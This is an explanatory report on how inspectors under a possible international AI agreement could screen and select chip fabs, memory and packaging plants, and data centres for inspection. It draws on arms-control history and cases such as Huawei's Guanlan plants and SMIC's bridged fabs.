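# Choosing which AI chip plants and data centres to inspect

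## Why screen many AI hardware sites and inspect only a few?

Inspecting AI hardware is a proposed way to check whether countries keep an agreement that limits or monitors the specialised chips used to train and run large AI systems. Inspectors from an international body, or from other countries in the agreement, would visit the factories that make the chips and the data centres that house them. As of December 2026, no such agreement appears to be in force. Researchers have worked out a good deal of what inspectors could look for, borrowing heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control, but have written much less about how inspectors would choose which sites to inspect.

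Inspectors have to choose among sites because there are more possible sites than they could visit. The usual approach has two steps, screening and then in-depth inspection. *Screening* is a quick first look at many sites, using records, satellite images or short visits, to decide which need closer study. In an *in-depth inspection*, inspectors examine equipment, records and products, and can question staff. The *candidate list* contains all the sites they choose from. A *declared site* is one that its government or owner has reported to the inspectors. Any other site is undeclared, whether somebody is hiding it or just failed to report it.

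### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 starts as a pattern on a silicon wafer, a disc usually 300 millimetres across. A logic fab, the factory that makes processor dies, builds up the circuits in hundreds of steps, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors check a fab's capacity by measuring its floor area or counting its lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Either figure puts an upper bound on output, and the type of machine indicates which chips the fab can make. Inspectors could also take samples, if necessary midway through production.

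AI chips may be hard to tell from other chips when they leave the fab. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Much of the rest goes to companies such as Apple and Qualcomm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, states in one place that AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips, and in another that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside. It distinguishes AI chips by their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices and their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips beside the processor. The HBM is added only after the die leaves the fab.

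HBM comes from separate memory plants. An H100 has five or six working stacks, so counting the stacks that leave a plant would show the maximum number of such chips that anyone could build from them. It would also be informative to know where the stacks go, since the same four designers took more than 90% of the supply by value in 2025.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and the HBM into one working chip. The main technique is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and the four designers again used over 90% of capacity. A packaging plant is the first place where inspectors could count complete AI chips. They could also compare output with the plant's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. The chips then go through final testing at extreme temperatures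 and voltages, where inspectors could compare the number of good chips with the number shipped. Epoch AI also estimates that the fab finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip ships and that packaging starts about eight weeks before, so inspectors who sampled a batch at the fab would have roughly two weeks before it entered packaging.

Manufacturers next mount the chips on boards, put the boards into servers and send the servers to data centres. At this stage, inspectors mainly want to know where the servers are going. Under the draft treaty, governments would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips (16 *H100-equivalents*). The register would list each cluster's location, chip type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

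At the data centre, inspectors would compare the register with the chips in the racks. Under the procedure described in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), inspectors name a random sample of chip identifiers, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they check that each one is present and untampered with. Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors check the site's total computing capacity, and activity logs if agreements require chips to keep them.

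### Few factories, many data centres

A handful of companies control the early stages. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, essentially all CoWoS capacity. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the HBM. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced dies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that probably only two or three plants ran the process used to make most AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats this concentration as an asset worth protecting, partly because it leaves fewer facilities to monitor.

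China is building its own supply chain, which the figures above describe poorly. Epoch AI's component estimates do not track Huawei or Cambricon, two Chinese designers of AI chips. The contract chipmaker SMIC had 5.4% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against TSMC's 72.5%, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives CXMT 9% of the market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory used to build HBM stacks. These shares cover all products, so they indicate the companies' size but are a poor guide to their AI output. CXMT's share nearly doubled in the year to mid-2026, and analysts quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) were asking how much of its new money would go into HBM.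 A list of candidate sites based only on TSMC's partners would miss these companies' plants.

Data centres are far more numerous than fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, about the load of 10,000 H100s. The paper considers this figure probably too low because it misses company-owned and Chinese facilities. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, or roughly 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Fabs and data centres also differ in how reliably outsiders can identify them.

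### What the two steps have to get right

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) briefly describes the method, which is to find suspect sites through satellite images and open sources and then inspect them. For this to work, the inspectors need to know whether their list of candidate sites is complete, which sites on it rank highest, and how many visits are enough.

A made-up case shows how the list, the screening and the visits depend on one another. Suppose that 100 plants are on the list, one of them is breaking the rules, inspectors can visit ten a year, and a visit to the violator always uncovers the violation. If inspectors choose at random, they have a 10% chance of finding the violator that year. If screening narrows the field to 20 plants and the violator is among them, ten visits give a 50% chance. If screening dropped the violator because it looked harmless, or if it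 was never on the list, the chance is zero however many of the 20 they visit.

A practical worry is that lists of AI sites may be incomplete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's public catalogue of frontier data centres covers facilities that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The catalogue is meant to cover only large facilities, and a government with intelligence services should do better. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. Baker's review found that the older safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

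### Why inspectors cannot go everywhere

A mature inspectorate might be able to visit every large data centre at least once a year. Baker points out that the IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centres ran from 100 to 1,000. But if the agreement also covered smaller clusters, bringing tens of thousands of sites into scope, even an IAEA-sized programme would leave most of them unvisited in any year. A new inspectorate would also start out much smaller than the IAEA is now.

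Staff time is one limit on how many sites can be inspected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as labour-intensive, though governments could deploy it now. A full stocktaking at a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days, according to an IAEA article that Baker cites. At that pace, with ten inspectors per site, inspecting a thousand data centres once would take 70,000 to 140,000 inspector-days. Randomly sampling chips would shorten the visits, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has yet run such an inspection under an AI agreement.

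Disruption is harder to estimate. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day and, to be deliberately pessimistic, that AI chips produced all of the world's economic output. The estimated loss was 0.006% of gross world product, about three times the equivalent figure for nuclear inspections. But Baker also assumed that inspectors could check a fab's production without interrupting it, for instance by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines, and acknowledges that the costs could be much higher if they cannot.

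Owners also have secrets to protect. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to establish that a data centre is not running a forbidden training job, but not enough to learn what it is doing instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and would confine inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. Governments also have reason to be reluctant, since a foreign inspector may be a spy. Scher and colleagues expect that some armed forces and intelligence agencies will want no monitoring of their data centres, and their draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites. This complicates any ranking, because the sites that most worry other countries may be the ones where inspectors can see least.

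The number of visits is therefore partly a matter of bargaining, as the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s showed. Seismometers were used for screening, but they could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit some of the doubtful places. By 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union, which suspected that inspection was a cover for espionage, offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Scher and colleagues attribute the omission to the difficulty of detecting underground tests. That was part of the reason, but better instruments would not have settled how much foreign access each government should accept. The United States and Russia did later agree on a number in the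 New START treaty, which provided for 18 inspections a year.

### How far the proposals go

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Seven include on-site inspectors to check how chips are used, but only three include inspections of chip fabs.

In one of the more detailed works, Wasil and colleagues list what inspectors could examine at fabs and data centres but give no rule for choosing among sites. Baker, in another, recommends short-notice, randomly timed visits and gives a formula for how many chips to examine, but does not explain how to divide visits between, for example, a packaging plant and a data centre.

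Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to a screening rule. For an agreement that limits large training runs, they would exclude facilities that cannot support such a run and then verify what the remaining ones are doing. But they acknowledge that if developers can spread one training run over several data centres, sites with around 5,000 chips each may matter, and inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small ones.

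The 2025 draft treaty aims to make choosing among sites unnecessary by forbidding governments, in Article V, to keep AI chips in more places than can feasibly be monitored. The treaty's technical body could order further consolidation. The commentary also suggests a staged approach, in which governments would declare and centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents first and those above 10,000 next. For production, Article VI covers HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, but it leaves the definition of a chip production facility and the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written. Consolidation would shorten the list of declared data centres but would not help inspectors decide which undeclared buildings to inspect.

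As of late 2026, none of this has been implemented. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist. Their plan depends on a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto, and on some arrangement for Taiwan, where TSMC is based. They suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments do already have export controls, most importantly the American controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and *The Closing Window* urges them to let such equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime. Baker advises starting with a limited system and leaving room for it to grow, since each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one.

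## How easily can chip factories and packaging plants be recognised?

Inspectors can put a factory on the candidate list only after somebody recognises it as a chip plant. Whether it can make parts good enough for AI chips and whether it is making them are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. Outsiders can often tell only that it is a chip plant.

| Judgement | Logic fab | HBM memory | Advanced packaging |
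|---|---|---|---|
| It is a chip plant | Images of the building and its utilities; permits; power and water use | The same | The same, though the building may resemble other factories |
| It can make AI-grade parts | Its lithography machines; laboratory study of chips it has made | Machines for making vertical connections through the memory dies and for stacking them | Machines for joining large dies and HBM on a common base |
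| It is making them now | Wafer samples and production records | Wafer samples; deliveries to stacking lines | Counts of finished chips; deliveries of HBM |

Scher and Thiergart suggest using satellite imagery to spot fabs under construction. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, though the rating is their judgement rather than a test result. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. That should work reasonably well, since a fab drawing almost no power cannot be processing wafers. High power use is much less informative, because the air filters and pumps run whatever the fab is making, and for a while even if it is making nothing.

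### Logic fabs

Logic fabs are hard to overlook. Wafers must stay free of dust, so the machines stand in a cleanroom, a hall where fans push filtered air down from the ceiling. In December 2022 TSMC said each building of Fab 18, its 5- and 3-nanometre complex in southern Taiwan, had a cleanroom of 58,000 square metres, about twice the size of a standard logic fab. It expected to invest more than NT$1.86 trillion (about $60 billion) in the whole complex.

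A large fab draws 100 megawatts or more. It also needs very pure water to rinse wafers. TSMC expected its first fab in Arizona to need about 4.7 million gallons (18,000 cubic metres) of water a day before recycling. Fabs use so much nitrogen that a gas supplier often builds a plant next door. They also use toxic or flammable gases such as arsine, phosphine and silane, which normally need permits and separate storage. An analyst would look for a very large, nearly windowless building surrounded by chillers, exhaust scrubbers, water treatment and gas tanks. Memory fabs also have all of these, and display-panel factories have most of them.

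There are few relevant sites. The previous section's estimate that two or three plants ran the main process for AI chips covers only TSMC's production. A worldwide list would also need to include SMIC's advanced fabs, Huawei's own plant in Shenzhen, and probably Samsung's and Intel's fabs, which have leading-edge processes even where they make few AI chips.

Whether a fab can make AI-grade dies depends mostly on its machines. ASML's most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus, weigh 180 tons and cost around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer in China. ASML's delivery records would list nearly every leading-edge logic and memory fab outside China.

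The same test fails in China, where SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV. It uses immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that these machines shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print finer patterns in fewer steps. SMIC makes up some of the difference by exposing the same layer several times. ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), and many of them go to fabs that make much simpler chips. Owning one therefore shows only that a fab might be able to make AI dies.

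Finished products are better evidence, and studying them doesn't require access to the fab. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found that SMIC had made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9030, with a more advanced version of its technology (Bloomberg Government, *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds*, 2025). But such a study can't be done until the product is on sale, and it may identify the company without identifying the building. Inspectors also learn little from a phone processor about how many AI dies the same line is producing.

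### Memory fabs

HBM is made from DRAM, so the search for HBM production starts with DRAM fabs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron run theirs at roughly ten campuses in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and the United States. CXMT's plants in China would add a few more. There appears to be no public list of which buildings on these campuses make wafers for HBM at any given time.

A DRAM fab is about as conspicuous from outside as a logic fab. Micron plans to build four fabs at a site near Syracuse, New York, each with about 600,000 square feet (56,000 square metres) of cleanroom, at a total cost of about $100 billion over two decades. According to planning documents, the finished site would need around 16 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and 48 million gallons of water a day. That is an average of about 460 megawatts and 12 million gallons (45,000 cubic metres) a day per fab. Few other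 factories of that size use so much of both electricity and water.

It is much harder to tell an HBM plant from an ordinary memory plant. An HBM wafer needs thousands of tiny vertical holes filled with copper, called through-silicon vias, which carry signals between the layers of the stack. The maker has to etch and fill the holes, grind the wafers thin, and stack and bond the dies. The machines for these extra steps fit inside an existing building, so a company can move production from ordinary memory to HBM without any change visible to a satellite.

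Stacking need not happen at the fab either. In April 2024 SK Hynix announced a $3.87 billion plant in Indiana to package HBM, thousands of kilometres from the Korean fabs that make its wafers. Inspectors looking for HBM production would therefore have to consider fabs with no stacking line as well as stacking plants with no fab.

A plant can make HBM without EUV machines, as Micron did with HBM3E, a recent generation. Process names are also an unreliable guide. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe how American export rules covered CXMT's advanced DRAM in 2022 but stopped covering it in 2023, after a change in how the rules measured the spacing of its circuits. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19, although the process itself had not changed. An inspector would do better to measure a sample than to rely on the declared name.

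This suggests putting every modern DRAM fab on the candidate list and leaving inspectors to determine on site which ones make HBM. Inspectors could check wafers from the line for through-silicon vias, which would distinguish HBM wafers from ordinary DRAM wafers, and check where the fab sends its output.

### Advanced packaging plants

TSMC lists five advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, which it calls backend fabs, and has been adding more in Chiayi and Tainan. Counting all the plants that package AI chips is harder because contract packagers, such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, also carry out some of the steps and are adding capacity. Hundreds of other plants around the world package chips, most with simpler methods.

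Packaging plants vary a lot in cost and size. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) cites reports of a $2.9 billion TSMC packaging plant in Taiwan and an $84 million semiconductor campus in Indiana. TSMC's Zhunan plant, which opened in June 2023, stands on 14.3 hectares. Amkor plans a campus in Arizona with more than 750,000 square feet (70,000 square metres) of cleanroom, at a cost of about $7 billion. Companies publish much less about the power and water use of individual packaging plants than they do for fabs, so typical figures are hard to give.

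Advanced packaging resembles a simplified version of a fab's work. In the best-known form of CoWoS, the processor die and the HBM sit on an interposer, a slice of silicon with fine wiring that connects them. Making and joining these parts takes lithography, etching, copper plating and bonding machines, in a cleanroom that can usually be less strict than a fab's. The wiring is far coarser than the circuits on the die, so old lithography machines are good enough. The plant still needs nitrogen and some etching gases, but it has little use for the arsine and phosphine that a logic fab needs because it does not build transistors.

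A plant with the right machines for packaging AI chips may instead be packaging processors for network switches or other specialised chips. HBM deliveries are probably the best clue, because AI chips use nearly all of the supply. A plant that receives many HBM stacks is almost certainly assembling AI chips or something similar. Inspectors could learn about these deliveries from records or by watching the loading dock, but not from the shape of the building.

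### Are packaging plants harder to recognise than fabs?

No study appears to have measured how easily analysts can recognise chip factories and packaging plants. A suitable test would be to show analysts unlabelled images of fabs, packaging plants, display factories and unrelated buildings, and count their mistakes. Until someone does this, any comparison of the two kinds of plant rests on what people know about them.

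Size is a less reliable sign of a packaging plant than of a logic fab. Amkor's planned cleanroom is larger than the one in each building of TSMC's Fab 18, so a big packaging plant would show up in satellite images. But a plant meant to package a modest number of AI chips could be much smaller, whereas a logic fab needs most of its many types of machine even at low output.

Fabs and packaging plants differ more clearly in their equipment. No machine is as sure a sign of a packaging plant as an EUV machine is of a leading-edge fab. Chinese companies can also supply more of the equipment for a packaging plant than for a logic fab. According to Tom's Hardware, they provided 18% of the lithography equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, mostly machines for older chips and for packaging. Foreign sales records would therefore miss more of the equipment in a Chinese packaging plant than in a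 Chinese logic fab.

Packaging plants are also harder to recognise than advanced logic fabs because there are so many packagers. An analyst who found an unfamiliar packaging plant would have hundreds of innocent explanations for it, but very few for an unfamiliar advanced logic fab.

Companies can also put packaging lines in buildings designed for something else. In August 2024 TSMC agreed to buy Innolux's display-panel factory in Tainan for NT$17.14 billion, and it has since been turning it into a packaging plant. The building already had cleanrooms and heavy utilities. Satellite images from before and after the sale might show new equipment arriving but would not show a new factory. Turning an ordinary warehouse into an advanced logic fab would be much harder, because the lithography machines need very stable floors and the fab needs large spaces above and below the cleanroom for air, pipes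 and pumps.

However, the packaging plants that matter most today are easy to find because their owners publicise them. OODA Loop's *China tweets satellite photos of Taiwan’s critical Hsinchu chip hub* notes that one of TSMC's stands in Hsinchu Science Park among seven of the company's wafer fabs. An inspector with a list from TSMC could find its plants easily. The expectation therefore looks right for undeclared plants, particularly small or converted ones, and mostly irrelevant for declared plants.

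### The three plants at Guanlan

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was behind three manufacturing sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen near the company's headquarters. The newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*. Planet Labs images of the area from 2022, when construction began, and April 2025 showed that a huge complex had gone up in between. All three factories had the same distinctive style.

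Of the three sites, Huawei's own was meant to make 7-nanometre phone processors and Ascend AI chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025). SwaySure, a start-up that supplies memory for Huawei's cars and consumer products, ran the second. The third belonged to SiCarrier, which was spun out of a Huawei laboratory and mainly makes chipmaking machines. Images could show when the buildings went up and how big they were, but an analyst judging by appearance could easily have mistaken the machine factory for a fab.

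It was also unclear whether Huawei's plant was working, because two articles summarising the same newspaper report disagreed. TrendForce said that construction was nearly finished but that full operation was at least a year away, since Huawei planned to rely on untested Chinese equipment. heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* said that the plant had started up and was already producing 7-nanometre chips. A finished shell and a working AI chip line would get very different relevance scores, but they might look the same in a photograph of the roof.

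Ownership was also in dispute. Huawei denied links to SiCarrier and SwaySure, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*, but the Financial Times' sources described them as closely tied to the company. Experts also disagreed about what PXW, a neighbouring chipmaker, could make. Patel and colleagues called it a producer of advanced logic chips, while the Financial Times, using information from the US Commerce Department, listed it among the makers of older types of chip.

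Rumours that Huawei was involved in building five chip plants had circulated since 2023, according to heise. But no public account said what each of the Guanlan buildings was probably for until nearly three years after construction began. Intelligence agencies may well have known sooner. Inspectors could easily have put the sites on a candidate list by 2023, but would have found them hard to rank. It eventually took information from people to tell the three factories apart.

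### What counts as one site?

In a second Chinese case, Patel and colleagues described two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed link with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. For production purposes, the two fabs formed one continuous cleanroom, so inspectors would have to decide whether such a pair is one plant or two before they could count their candidates.

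American export rules treated the two buildings as separate facilities, at least when the article appeared in October 2024. One was on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, because it worked on advanced logic for AI chips. The other officially ran only older processes and could import many machines that its neighbour could not. Wafers from the restricted building could cross the bridge for a step on one of those machines and then come back.

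Patel and colleagues clearly think this was happening, but they base their argument on how easy the bridge made it, not on records of wafers crossing. They also found similar arrangements without a bridge. Pengjin, which was not on the Entity List, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which was on the list. A new Pensun fab in Shenzhen stood next to a SMIC plant. A company could also have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab it chose. Patel and colleagues conclude that export officials should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, on the assumption that nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country.

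An agreement with inspections could be less sweeping, because inspectors could visit sites to check. But they would need a definition of a site, and the obvious ones have problems. If each building is a site, inspectors at SMIC could choose the older-process building and find machines that matched its declaration, while the wafers that mattered could be on the other side of the bridge. If a site is whatever one company owns in one place, the operator can set up another company, as happened repeatedly around Huawei. Using the outer fence as the boundary works for an isolated plant, but at Hsinchu Science Park it would put much of Taiwan's chip industry into a single site.

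A better test might be whether unfinished wafers can move between buildings without passing a point that inspectors watch. The two SMIC fabs would then count as one site, regardless of who owned them or what each was licensed to do. Pengjin and PXW could count as two sites if inspectors monitored their gates, and otherwise as one. Since this test covers only wafers, governments would also have to declare the serial number and location of each important machine, so that inspectors could tell if one was moved between sites.

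The definition also affects which wafers the records cover. Suppose the advanced building reports 10,000 wafers started and 10,000 finished in a month, while another 2,000 start next door, cross the bridge for their most difficult steps and return. The advanced building's figures would agree with each other even though they omit those 2,000 wafers. A material balance around both buildings would cover all 12,000, and inspectors would not have to count the wafers crossing the bridge.

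Governments would probably bargain over how much of a complex counts as one site. A country that had agreed to a fixed number of visits a year would gain from splitting its complexes into many sites, because each visit would then cover less. Inspectors would prefer larger sites, though these take longer to examine and expose more unrelated work. The draft treaty leaves the definition of a chip production facility to an annex that has not been written, so the question remains open.

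### Could a country build a secret fab?

If a government could build a complete AI chip fab without anyone noticing, inspections of known plants would be of limited use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this is infeasible today because a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Secret construction would become easier if developers needed fewer or simpler chips to build a dangerous system, because a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. They argue that even this fab would be larger and easier to detect than a data centre holding enough chips to break the agreement, so the search for hidden data centres would fail before the search for hidden fabs.

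They make the case in a few sentences and do not model a fab. Other researchers broadly agree with them. Scher and Thiergart write that building a chip supply chain covertly appears very difficult, and that rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. They also note that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, so observers might be able to notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. Scher and colleagues expect even classified government programmes to have obtained their chips through channels that leave records.

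Equipment purchases can help reveal large fabs. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would buy $7.3 billion of foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The network used many company names, but analysts outside the Chinese government could still see purchases on that scale. It would therefore be very hard to equip a fab large enough to rival TSMC's without being noticed.

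China's work on EUV shows that a state can hide a large project, and that the technology takes years to develop. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, which filled nearly an entire factory floor. Former ASML engineers worked there under false names with matching identity cards. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies. The project was part of a six-year government effort involving thousands of engineers. People inside it eventually talked to reporters, which suggests that whistleblowers can help expose such projects, but by then the machine had been producing EUV light for months.

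The prototype had not made any working chips. The government's target for doing so was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Progress since then seems modest. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the prototype had still not exposed a wafer. One Chinese research group had reached about 100 watts of EUV output, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date.

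Outside experts are more doubtful and do not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within the next decade, according to Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Jo also quotes Korean professors who see recent announcements partly as a bid for funding and looser export controls. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, though a follower knows that the method works and can copy parts of it. On any of these timetables, a secret Chinese fab in the next year or two would have to do without Chinese EUV machines.

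A country might not need EUV machines to make AI chips. By October 2024, Huawei had put tens of thousands of wafers through SMIC's DUV-based processes to make the main die of its AI chips, according to Patel and colleagues. These chips are worse than Nvidia's, and many dies reportedly fail. An agreement that limits total computing capacity would still have to count these chips, since a country can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

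By a rough calculation, a fab that started only 1,000 wafers a month could make a secret stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents in under a year. Large commercial fabs start tens of thousands of wafers a month. If each finished chip had a third of an H100's capacity, the stock would take 300,000 chips. About 60 dies the size of an H100's fit on a wafer, so if half of them worked, the fab would need 10,000 wafers. If only a fifth worked, it would need 25,000 wafers and about two years.

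Lithography would not be much of an obstacle for a plant making 1,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needed 50 immersion exposures, the plant would have to make 50,000 exposures a month. A machine handling 100 wafers an hour, less than a third of the rate of ASML's current flagship, could do that in 500 of the month's roughly 720 hours. One machine might be enough, and two would leave room for breakdowns. The other equipment is harder to scale down, because even a small line needs a full set of machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement, and people who can make them work together.

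Until recently a country would have had to get the lithography machines from abroad, but China is starting to make its own. Aishengna, a state-owned company, planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Tom's Hardware is sceptical of the larger number. The first machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing, many critical components still come from Japan, and nobody has published figures for the machines' speed or accuracy. Five machines a year would do little for China's commercial chip industry, but on the arithmetic above, one or two that worked well could supply a small undeclared line.

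The older ASML machines are also becoming harder to track. Reuters found that an auction site in China was selling used ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. Chinese fabs have been using independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep machines running in case foreign suppliers stop servicing them. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban such servicing at SMIC, Huawei and three other companies. The ban would probably hurt their production, but it might also remove one of the better ways of knowing where the machines are, since ASML's engineers would no longer visit them.

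Besides dies, the same 300,000 chips would need HBM and packaging, so the country would also have to build secret plants for those, divert output from declared ones or draw on stocks it had put aside. Each of these gives inspectors another chance to notice something. This is probably the best reason to think Koopmanschap and Barten are right about a complete and wholly hidden supply chain.

"Infeasible" seems too strong for a smaller deception at a known plant. The operator of a declared fab could under-report its wafer output, or install extra machines in a part of the building that inspectors had not seen. Baker proposes different checks for these two deceptions and for an undeclared fab. To catch under-reporting, inspectors would look for undeclared purchases of materials and watch the gates for unreported shipments. To find hidden machines, they would check the building against its design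 plans for secret rooms. For undeclared fabs, they would depend on satellites and other national intelligence to spot the construction. The SMIC and Guanlan cases suggest that deception at a known site is more likely than a fab where nobody expects one, because the known site already has power, gases and staff, and one more delivery of equipment attracts little attention.

The candidate list should therefore include every fab with EUV or immersion DUV machines, even if its owner says it makes memory or older kinds of chip. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and in China that would have to include equipment made there. Chinese suppliers provided 35% of the equipment the country's fabs bought in 2025, and since the end of that year at least half the equipment for new capacity has had to be domestic, according to Tom's Hardware. Sales records from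 ASML and other foreign companies will cover a shrinking share of the equipment in new Chinese fabs, so inspectors would also need delivery records from Aishengna, SiCarrier and their competitors.

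## How easily can AI data centres be recognised?

A large AI data centre is about as conspicuous as a chip fab because it needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of which stands outdoors. A small one can look like any other commercial building. Data centres seem to become conspicuous at around 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, though there is little evidence for this threshold.

### How analysts find a data centre

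Most public searches for data centres start with written sources. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's researchers learn of data centres from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and commercial databases, then look for the buildings in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

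In satellite images, a modern AI data centre can be distinguished from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. Backup generators are plainer boxes in a row along the walls. The substation, which takes power from the grid, usually looks like a grey slab covered in metal frames and cables in the United States, but in China it is often inside a building. A hall of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026).

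Permits provide details that images lack. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the documents give the number of generators and the power of each. Some also include blueprints and the owner's name. Backup capacity often roughly indicates a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centres increasingly install much less backup than they would need at full load. Permits also describe plans, which may change, and many local governments don't put them online.

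Cooling gets the most attention because it is a good guide to power. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little direct information about a site's power use, which indicates its computing capacity and cost. However, Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. An inspector who looked only for fans would miss it, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

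A finished building may still be empty, so analysts also look for signs that it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, relies partly on coloured streaks over the cooling fans in a satellite image. The streaks appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment while the blades turn. In another image, water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that they were still operating.

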